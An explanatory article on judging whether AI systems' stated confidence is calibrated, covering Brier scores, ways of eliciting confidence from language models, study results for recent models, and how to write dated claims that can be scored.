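# Using an AI system's stated confidence to make decisions

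## What it means for an AI system's confidence to be calibrated

Many AI systems can state how likely an answer is to be right, either as a figure such as 80% or in a phrase such as "almost certainly". A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence should turn out to be true, and about 60% of those to which it gives 60%. Meteorologists developed the idea to check weather forecasts, psychologists adopted it to study human judgement, and researchers now apply the same definitions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

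Some decisions depend directly on calibration. Suppose a mathematician has a few free months, a long list of unsolved problems, and an AI system that estimates its chance of solving each one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set up nearly this situation. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, and to give a probability for each before trying. They then dropped 13 entries that had already been solved or had faulty wording. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%.

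A mathematician who took the figures at face value would have expected about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine of the 87 problems. The figures were still useful for deciding where to begin, because the model solved four of the 17 problems rated 75% or higher and only five of the other 70. With nine successes, it is hard to say how much starting with the higher-rated problems would have helped. Before using a system's confidence, a user needs to know how often claims at a given figure come true, and whether claims with higher figures come true more often than claims with lower ones.

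A system's stated confidence alone doesn't show whether that confidence is calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave several models a chart-reading quiz. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and answered 97.1% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.8%, but answered 84.3% correctly.

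### The terms

Stated confidence is the probability that a system attaches to a claim or answer, or the words it uses to express that probability. Hesitation is any sign that the system is unsure: a low probability, a hedge, a clarifying question, a pause in the middle of a task, or an abstention. Abstention means declining to answer because the system does not know. A chatbot that declines for policy reasons to explain how to make a nerve agent is not abstaining, and its refusal does not show how sure it was.

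The outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. When a question already has an answer, as with the charts, the claim is that the system's answer is right. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that come true. For the 87 conjectures, it was 10.3%.

An AI system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of its claims that turn out to be true. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. Across six sets of questions, the 11 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of nine percentage points.

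Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to claims that come true than to claims that do not. A common way to measure it is to pair every true claim with every false one and calculate how often the true claim got the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The score is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect sorting, and the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested scored 71%.

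### What a 70% chance of rain commits a forecaster to

A weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 50 of them, the forecaster is overconfident at that figure, and if it rains on 85, underconfident. A calibration curve plots how often it rained against the forecast chance of rain, for the 10% days, the 20% days and so on, and for a calibrated forecaster it follows the diagonal.

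Checking whether rain forecasts are calibrated does not require a theory of the "true" chance of rain on a given day. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid doubted that this chance could be determined in practice, and pointed out that calibration avoids the problem because it involves only the forecasts and the weather.

People can learn to give calibrated probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the experiments on human judgement in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while most other people were overconfident on most tasks. They suspected that the forecasters' years of daily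 practice with probabilities explained the difference, though they had little direct evidence on training.

A model can have an average gap of zero between its confidence and its accuracy without being calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to give the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the true age. On the hardest version, the models averaged 34% confidence when the real chance was under 10%, while on easy versions they tended to be underconfident. Averaging across all versions partly cancels these errors.

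### Two forecasters, ten days

Two forecasters give a chance of rain each morning for ten days, and it rains on three of those days. One gives 30% every morning, while the other gives 90% on some mornings and 50% on the rest.

| Days | Rainy days among them | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | 3 | 30% | 90% |
| Five days | 0 | 30% | 50% |

Suppose two forecasters predict the chance of rain for the same ten days, and it rains on three of them. The first says 30% every day. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days given 30%, but the forecasts are useless for choosing a day for a picnic. The second says 50% on five days and 90% on the other five. This forecaster is badly overconfident, because the forecasts average 70% and it never rains on the 50% days. But all three rainy days are among the 90% days, so someone who picnicked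 only on the 50% days would stay dry.

A listener can correct the second fault using a record of past claims and their outcomes. Dawid mentions the usual remedy: if it rains on 20% of the days on which a forecaster says 30%, the listener should take 30% to mean 20%. Here the listener would take 90% to mean 60%, and 50% to mean something close to zero. Such a correction is possible in principle, but ten days are far too few to establish it, and it helps only if later days follow the same pattern.

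No such correction helps the first forecaster, because the listener would replace 30% with the same number on all ten days. Better forecasts require new information, perhaps from asking the forecaster a different question or checking a barometer.

Both faults occur in practice. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 real rain forecasts for the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed about half of the forecasts of 80% or more and only 7% of those below 20%. These forecasts have the second forecaster's fault, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence in its conjectures has the same fault.

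In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small language models from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family. They compared the confidence that the models expressed in words with how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed with one another. On 842 test items, the verbal confidence, once converted to probabilities, was off by 3.7 points on average, and the agreement signal was off by 7.0. Verbal confidence looked better calibrated largely because it stayed near the base rate of 28%. By the study's measure of sorting, it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as the agreement signal did.

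On at least some tasks, newer models' average confidence is closer to their accuracy, and their confidence differs more between right and wrong answers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested 19 models on telling photographs from AI-made faces. Of the 14 models tested in June 2026, most were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points, and most had average confidence that differed by no more than two points between right and wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and was 8.5 points more confident on average when it was right than when it was wrong.

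Discrimination, like calibration, describes a system on a particular kind of question, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't be said to have good discrimination in general. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested the model on a narrower task, identifying the answer written by a teenager, and found no detectable relation between its confidence and whether it was right (a correlation of −0.015 over 309 answers).

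### The Brier score

A single number that penalises both faults is useful for comparing forecasters, and the usual choice is the one that Brier proposed in the same 1950 article. In its modern form, for N claims with stated probabilities p and outcomes o:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

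Suppose a system gives 90% confidence to a claim that turns out to be true, and 60% and 20% to two claims that turn out to be false. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the squared gaps between confidence and outcome are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The average penalty is about 0.14, and most of it comes from the claim given 60%.

Over the ten days, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.29. (Brier got 0.42 for the same 30% example because his original formula also counts the gap for "no rain", which doubles the score.) If the listener corrects the second forecaster's figures to 60% and 0%, the score for those days drops to 0.12, so the overconfident forecasts were more informative than the first forecaster's. Similarly, the agreement signal from the Qwen models scored better than their verbal confidence, 0.147 against 0.171, even though it was worse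 calibrated. Statisticians can split the score into parts that show how much each fault contributes.

Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Brier was worried about forecasters who "play the system" by announcing something other than what they think, and wanted a score that would give them no reason to. Say a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² otherwise, so the forecaster should expect

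q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The announcement affects only the first term, which falls to its minimum of zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score only by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they announce 70%, 0.25 if they announce 50%, and 0.30 if they announce 100%.

The unsquared gap lacks this property. Under that rule, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly stating 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. The same reasoning applies to an AI system, whose "belief" need only be the best probability its information supports. A developer who trains a system to minimize the unsquared gap, or a user who chooses between systems by it, is rewarding overconfidence.

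A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Always stating the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half of all claims come true and much less when few do. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 0.351 on the conjectures. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Saying 10% every time would have scored about 0.09, but nobody knew beforehand that the base rate was about 10%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes the same comparison on questions from the betting site Polymarket, with models that were given only the question. Stating the base rate scored about 0.216. Four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a real but small improvement, and the smallest model tested scored 0.234, worse than the base rate.

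### Why one miss at 90% proves little

Confidence can be calibrated only over a set of claims, because the outcome of a single claim can't show whether 90% was the right confidence. A calibrated system will still be wrong on about one in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence. Over ten such claims, the chance of at least one error is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if errors are independent, so a user who drops a system after its first confident error will probably drop it even if it is calibrated.

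Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that one false statement at 70% does not invalidate the assessment, but if a judge gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge. Most real cases lie in between. With twenty claims at 90%, a calibrated system should miss about two, and would miss six or more only about once in 90 such runs, so six misses are good reason to doubt its calibration. For the conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues calculated that if the stated probabilities had been right, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about one in 10²⁴. That calculation treats the problems as independent, although the same argument settled some of them, but no plausible allowance for this would make the stated probabilities credible.

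One wrong answer is still some evidence of poor calibration. A system that is right on only 60% of its 90% claims is four times as likely to get any one of them wrong as a calibrated system is. An error is stronger evidence when the stated confidence is higher, so a single early error at 99.9% is reason to doubt the system's calibration.

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, so whether a forecaster is calibrated can depend on which set we choose. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups. The forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated when all ten days form one group, which is the weakest kind of calibration. If we sort the days by whether the morning was overcast, 30% will probably be too low for one group and too high for the other.

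A model's confidence can also be close to its accuracy on average but far from it on some kinds of cases. One multilingual model in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.5 points across all its Portuguese test cases, but the gap was 31 points on cases involving dates and times. The overall average would have been little help to someone using that model to book appointments.

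## Getting a usable statement of confidence from the system

A record of past claims can show how far to trust a system's confidence only if the system produced every confidence figure in the record the same way. Language models give several signs of how sure they are, and these can differ for the same answer. Someone asking who won the 1908 Olympic marathon can request a percentage along with the name, request it in a second message, look for a "probably" in the reply, or ask the question ten times and count how often each name appears. With more access, they can also examine the computations behind the answer.

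| Method | What it measures | Extra cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number with the answer | The probability the model writes down as it answers | A few words of output | Anyone |
| Ask for a number afterwards | The model's assessment of a finished answer | One more request | Anyone |
| Read the hedges | How sure the wording sounds to a reader | Someone to interpret the wording | Anyone |
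| Repeat the question and count agreement | How consistently the model reaches the same answer | One full request per repeat | Anyone |
| Read token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured the words it wrote | Almost none | Users whose provider releases them |
| Read internal states | Patterns inside the model that go with right answers | Many questions with known answers, and technical skill | Developers, and anyone running a model with public weights |

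### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to add a line to the question, such as "Then give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your answer is correct." The alternative is to show the model its answer in a new request and ask how likely that answer is to be right. The two methods can produce quite different figures.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared ways to measure a model's confidence, using 99 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a short answer with a confidence, then assessed the same answer in a second request. The researchers also asked each model every question three more times and counted how many new answers matched the original. DeepSeek Flash got 90 questions right and Sonnet 5 got 91.

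| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: Brier score | DeepSeek Flash: discrimination | Sonnet 5: Brier score | Sonnet 5: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.042 | 96% | 0.049 | 94% |
| Number given afterwards | 0.132 | 92% | 0.061 | 96% |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.057 | 77% | 0.148 | 79% |
| The model's accuracy, stated every time | 0.083 | 50% | 0.074 | 50% |

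The last row is the base-rate baseline. DeepSeek Flash's second set of numbers did worse than this baseline because its average confidence fell to 78% on answers that were right 91% of the time. Those numbers still separated right answers from wrong ones well, so a correction could fix most of the problem. Sonnet 5's second set separated them slightly better than its first. With only eight or nine errors per model, small differences in the table mean little, but DeepSeek Flash's 13-point shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

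The wording of the request also affects the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once with a paraphrased request and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The models' figures should have stayed the same, but they moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed the 80% line. A user who accepts everything above 80% and checks the rest would have treated up to one answer in eleven differently because of the phrasing.

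Part of Sonnet 5's shift may be ordinary randomness, because its provider does not let users turn off random variation. Randomness does not explain DeepSeek Flash's shift, which was the largest even though the system ran at its least random setting. No wording was consistently better. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek Flash's discrimination from 92% to 94% but lowered Sonnet 5's from 96% to 93%. A user can therefore choose almost any clear wording but should then keep it, because a record of the system's confidence under one wording may not apply to another.

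For a longer text, it is better to ask for a confidence figure on each claim than one for the whole text. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Of these 100 claims, 88 could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia. The model's average confidence was higher for the 83 true claims (92%) than for the five false ones (83%), but one false claim still had a confidence of at least 90%.

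In the same experiment, the automatic marker first put the models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, several points too low, because it rejected answers such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a correct, high-confidence answer is marked wrong, the system looks overconfident, so a user should check apparent errors by hand before concluding that it is.

### Turning words into numbers

Systems often hedge unprompted, with phrases such as "I believe" or "it is likely that". These phrases carry information, but a Brier score requires a numerical probability. One reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, and if the claim turns out false, they will disagree about how wrong the system was.

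In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each hedging phrase a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. They collected hedges from three commercial models, had another model work each hedge into a set of unverifiable statements, and asked several models to rate how confident each statement sounded. Phrases with tightly clustered ratings can stand for a number, so they suit a confidence scale better than phrases with scattered ratings. The raters were language models, so human readers may disagree more or less than the ratings suggest. Yeh and colleagues also judge whole statements rather than single words, because "I believe it probably" sounds less sure than either hedge alone.

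A user who writes the prompt can avoid most of the difficulty by defining beforehand what each confidence term means. The scale below is an invented example, and using the same boundaries every time matters more than exactly where they fall.

| Phrase | Meaning | Figure to record if the system gives only the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 98% to 100% | 99% |
| Very likely | 90% to 98% | 94% |
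| Likely | 70% to 90% | 80% |
| More likely than not | 50% to 70% | 60% |
| Unlikely | 10% to 50% | 30% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% | 5% |

The ranges cover 0% to 100% without overlapping, and a figure on a boundary goes into the higher row. The ranges are narrower near the top because models' confidence tends to cluster there, and because 91% and 99% can call for different actions. Every prompt should include the scale and ask for the phrase and the number together. If a reply contains "likely" and 95%, the user records the 95% and notes the mismatch.

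Recording only phrases loses some precision, but usually not much. Announcing p when the probability is q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier penalty, so recording 80% for a claim anywhere between 70% and 90% adds at most 0.01. The broad "unlikely" row can add up to 0.04, so it is worth splitting for a user who often sees claims in that range.

For reports written before a scale was fixed, several readers who do not know the outcomes can each write down the percentage that a hedge suggests to them. The median goes into the record, and phrases on which the readers differ widely are left out. Once enough outcomes are known, the share of "likely" claims that came true is a better guide to how to read the system's "likely" than any reader's estimate.

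### Counting agreement

Repeating a question can help measure a language model's confidence because the model chooses its words partly at random. If it names Johnny Hayes as the marathon winner in seven of ten fresh conversations, the agreement signal for that answer is 70%. Unlike a confidence level the model states, this figure does not depend on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty.

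Repeating a question helps expose errors only when the wrong answers vary between attempts, and many do not. The Italian runner Dorando Pietri crossed the line first in the 1908 Olympic marathon, but officials disqualified him because he had received help. A model that had learned mostly the story of Pietri's finish might name him as the winner ten times out of ten. Meyer and colleagues found that all three repeats gave the same wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight. Someone who treated unanimous answers as safe would have accepted six of the 17 errors.

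Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than stated confidence did, at 77% and 79% against 94% or more. Ghosh and colleagues had found the opposite with the small Qwen models, whose verbal confidence stayed close to the base rate. One reason may be that newer models' stated confidence is more informative. Another may be that three repeats can produce only four different scores, whereas Ghosh and colleagues drew ten samples. The matching rule may also have made agreement less accurate, if it counted two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably improve results for either model.

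Repeating a question three times roughly quadruples its cost, so checking for agreement makes most sense for a few important answers. If the answers differ, the user has good reason to look further, but answers that all agree may still be wrong.

### Token probabilities and the meaning of a stated number

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. In a multiple-choice test, the probability it gives to the letter "B" directly measures how strongly it favours that option. In free text, the same answer can be worded as "Hayes", "Johnny Hayes" or "the American runner". The probability is split among these wordings, so each can look uncertain even when the model strongly favours that person. If the model reasons at length before answering, it may already have stated the answer in its reasoning,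 which makes the final token nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Many providers do not release these probabilities, so their users have to rely on the confidence the model states in writing. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how well stated confidence works as a substitute. Four models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, either as a number or on a scale of ten labelled levels. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. The models had not been told about this second stage when they stated their confidence.

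Kumaran then measured how well each signal predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would commit to it. Stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 51% to 68%, depending on the model and test, compared with 62% to 80% for token probabilities. Stated numbers predicted commitment better than correctness, by a median of 20 points, while the corresponding difference for token probabilities was about 2 points. In one test, Gemma 4 gave the number 100 on more than 98% of questions, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling answers apart. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also tracked commitment more closely than correctness.

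Part of this may be because the model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some cutoff. Its confidence would then predict the decision very well even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. So the stated numbers contained something besides evidence about the answer, either a separate readiness to commit or noise that also affected the later decision.

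Meyer and colleagues' much higher figures show that newer models' stated confidence can be far more informative, at least on trivia. The result still matters for anyone who follows up by asking "Are you sure?" If a model states 95% confidence and then gives the same answer again, it has probably repeated itself, so the second reply should not count as independent support.

A model that is more willing to commit when it is more confident can still ignore how bad an error would be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose anything from a tenth of a point to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty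 either, which is convenient for record-keeping but means that the user has to take the stakes into account.

### Reading internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs of error that don't appear in its text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the model as it processes a question and predicts something about the outcome. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three older open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They had the models answer each question up to 50 times to measure how often they got it right. They then fitted one probe to predict that accuracy and another to predict the model's stated confidence.

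In one of the Qwen models, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about its accuracy, but its stated confidence seemed to be based on something else. The two probes picked out directions in that activity that were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). When Miao and Ungar adjusted the activity so that the stated figure followed the accuracy probe, calibration error fell to between a seventh and a quarter of its previous level.

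The study also compared two ways of asking. When the model rated its chances without solving the problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one go, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were largely opposed. However, DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 gave very informative numbers when asked for them with their answers, and I would not expect a finding about small, older models to outweigh a direct test of newer ones.

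### Training with a scoring rule as the reward

Developers can also change the confidence a model states. According to earlier work that Miao and Ungar cite, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant pushes its stated confidence towards the top of the scale. Training with a reward that depends on the stated probability can lower it.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. They gave the model only information from before a cutoff date, and it made eight attempts at each question, each ending in a probability. A program scored each attempt against the outcome, and the training made attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely in future. They repeated the process with five scoring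 rules and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

All five scoring rules, including the Brier score, reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how heavily they penalize particular mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 2.3 for the 10% forecast. The logarithmic rule therefore discourages false near-certainty much more strongly. A rule called Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%, so a model's score improves very little if it learns to tell 5% from 15%.

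| Reward during training | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 points | 0.186 | 72% |
| Logarithmic | 4.3 points | 0.165 | 74% |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 4.5 points | 0.168 | 74% |
| Spherical | 5.4 points | 0.168 | 74% |
| Brier | 5.7 points | 0.165 | 75% |
| Beta(8,8) | 9.5 points | 0.173 | 74% |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands. Four of the rules cut it by roughly half or more, while discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, rose by at most three points. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the probability scale more accurately. Beta(8,8) left most of the original calibration error in place, so training with a rule that in theory rewards honesty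 can still produce poorly calibrated forecasts. The order of the best rules is uncertain because the main comparison used a single training run for each.

Users of commercial models cannot choose the reward used in training, and a developer can change it between versions. A new version may therefore need a new record of how often its answers are right at each level of stated confidence, even if it answers better overall.

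### How well calibrated the leading models are

The most recent public comparisons of the strongest models test whether they abstain when they do not know the answer, without having them state percentages. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics, including law, health and software. In its net score, a model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for abstaining. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, a much lower threshold than most users would want for an important decision.

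On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. Subtracting the net score from that percentage gives about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. So when Fable 5.2 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did this 4% of the time, but their net scores were no higher than 64, so they got at most about two-thirds of the questions right.

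The low rate makes Gemini 4's answers safer to accept, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%.

Fable 5.2 appears to be a large improvement on Fable 5.1. In September, Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 on an earlier set of questions from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got 24% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The current version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise in net score from 43 to 67 probably understates the progress.

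Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Fable 5.1, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, for almost the same net score. A user who mainly wants to avoid errors might have preferred Mythos 5. A published hallucination rate can also depend heavily on how it is measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's published rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% within three hours on launch day. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the model's performance.

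Older tests asked for percentages, and the results were poor. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) lists calibration errors of 34 to 89 points for the models of August 2025. The best of those models got 25% of the exam's 2,500 questions right. On the same exam, Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 50 points. These figures predate the current models. They also exaggerate the problem for everyday questions, because the exam's makers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it.

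How well more recent models are calibrated depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy on charts, while the Ultra version was badly overconfident about open conjectures. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after expert teams had used it on research tasks. Good calibration on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence in a research idea is reliable, and users need calibration figures for the kind of question they are asking.

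### A procedure for collecting the figures

For most users, the best starting point is a number given with the answer, since it costs almost nothing and did well for both models that Meyer and colleagues tested. Before settling on it, a user can try it against a number given afterwards on 50 to 100 questions with known answers. A trial of that size will reveal a large fault, such as DeepSeek Flash's 13-point shortfall, but it cannot rank two methods that are nearly as good as each other. After the trial, the method should stay fixed:

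1. Use one wording. Save the exact text of the request and paste it in each time. Ask for a separate figure for each claim, and always ask for the probability that the claim is true, never sometimes the probability that it is false.
2. Use one scale. Ask for a percentage from 0% to 100%, and if readers also need words, include the table of phrases in the prompt. Record the number exactly as the system gave it, without rounding or correcting it.
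3. Ask at the same moment in the exchange. If the first figure in the record came with the answer in a fresh conversation, all the others should too. A figure that the system revised after an objection from the user belongs in a separate column.
4. Log the model version with every figure, along with the date and any settings that affect the answer, such as web search or the amount of reasoning. A product name like "ChatGPT" is not enough, because the provider can change the model behind it. When the version changes, start a new record and repeat the trial.

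## Writing claims that can be scored by a stated date

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing company asks an AI system whether a supplier will deliver on time, and the system replies, "This supplier is probably reliable." The buyer cannot score that reply. If the next order comes two days late, the buyer could call the system wrong, decide that two days hardly matter, or recall that it only said "probably". The buyer could score the reply "There is an 80% chance that the goods-in log will show Order 117 reaching the warehouse by 31 March." The goods-in log is the warehouse's list of what arrived and when.

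The new version is a dated claim, meaning it has a probability, a date on which someone will judge it, and a rule for judging it. It has six parts, and the buyer can write some of them once for all orders.

| Part | For order 117 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The order reaches the warehouse | "Reliable" could also refer to quality or finances |
| Measure | Staff have booked in every unit ordered | Half the order arrives, and nobody knows whether that counts |
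| Date | The end of 31 March, warehouse time | A missing order might still arrive next week |
| Source | The goods-in log or, if it is lost, the carrier's signed delivery note | The supplier's emails and the log disagree |
| Probability | 80% | The buyer cannot compare confidence with results |
| When void | The buyer cancels or changes the order before it arrives | The buyer's change of plan counts as the system's error |

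The buyer should write the dated claim first and then ask for its probability, rather than converting the original "probably" into a number. Adding a date can change the probability a great deal. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later determine the answers. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always no. Many such plans go ahead eventually, so a "probably" that is right about the plan can still be badly wrong about whether it will happen by the stated date.

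### Testing the wording

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, recommend asking whether someone who saw the future could tell you definitely if the claim came true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock devised this test. "This supplier is probably reliable" fails it. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" also fails, because countries often fight without declaring war.

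Two sides can agree on the wording of a claim and later find that its ordinary words are ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and the two sides needed an arbiter.

A precise rule can also give an answer that differs from what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the question resolved as no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Similarly, if a lorry arrives on the evening of 31 March and a clerk logs it the next morning, the claim is false under the buyer's rule. If this happens often, the buyer should change the rule for future claims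 and leave the old results unchanged.

The source needed to score a claim also has to be available on the stated date. In January 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell predicted that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), staff could not score the prediction on time because they had not updated the estimate. When an expert checked 100 of the questions Bosse and colleagues' system wrote, three were void, all because the data needed to settle them were unavailable.

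Metaculus leaves a question unscored if nobody can establish what happened, or if events overturn one of its assumptions. The buyer can do the same, but should write down in advance the grounds for voiding a claim, because they may otherwise be tempted to void claims with embarrassing results.

### What the date does

The claim that order 117 will arrive can come true, but it can never be shown to be false unless it includes a date. If the date is 31 March, the claim is false if the log has no entry for the order at the end of that day. The date also stops people from reinterpreting the claim later, because an order that arrives on 4 April is late even if the buyer would have been happy with it.

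A date lets the buyer group claims by horizon, the time between making a claim and judging it. Grouping is useful because the system may be calibrated for claims a month ahead but not for claims a year ahead. A claim made on 1 March and judged on 31 March belongs with other one-month claims.

The choice between "by" and "in" can determine whether a claim is scored as true or false. The question-writing instructions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) use "by" a month to cover the whole period from now until then, and "in" a month to cover only that month. If the system makes its claim in early February and the order arrives on 26 February, "by 31 March" is true and "in March" is false.

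A claim needs more than a date to be scored, as old forecasts show. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead and concluded, for seven reasons, that past forecasting exercises offered little to learn from.

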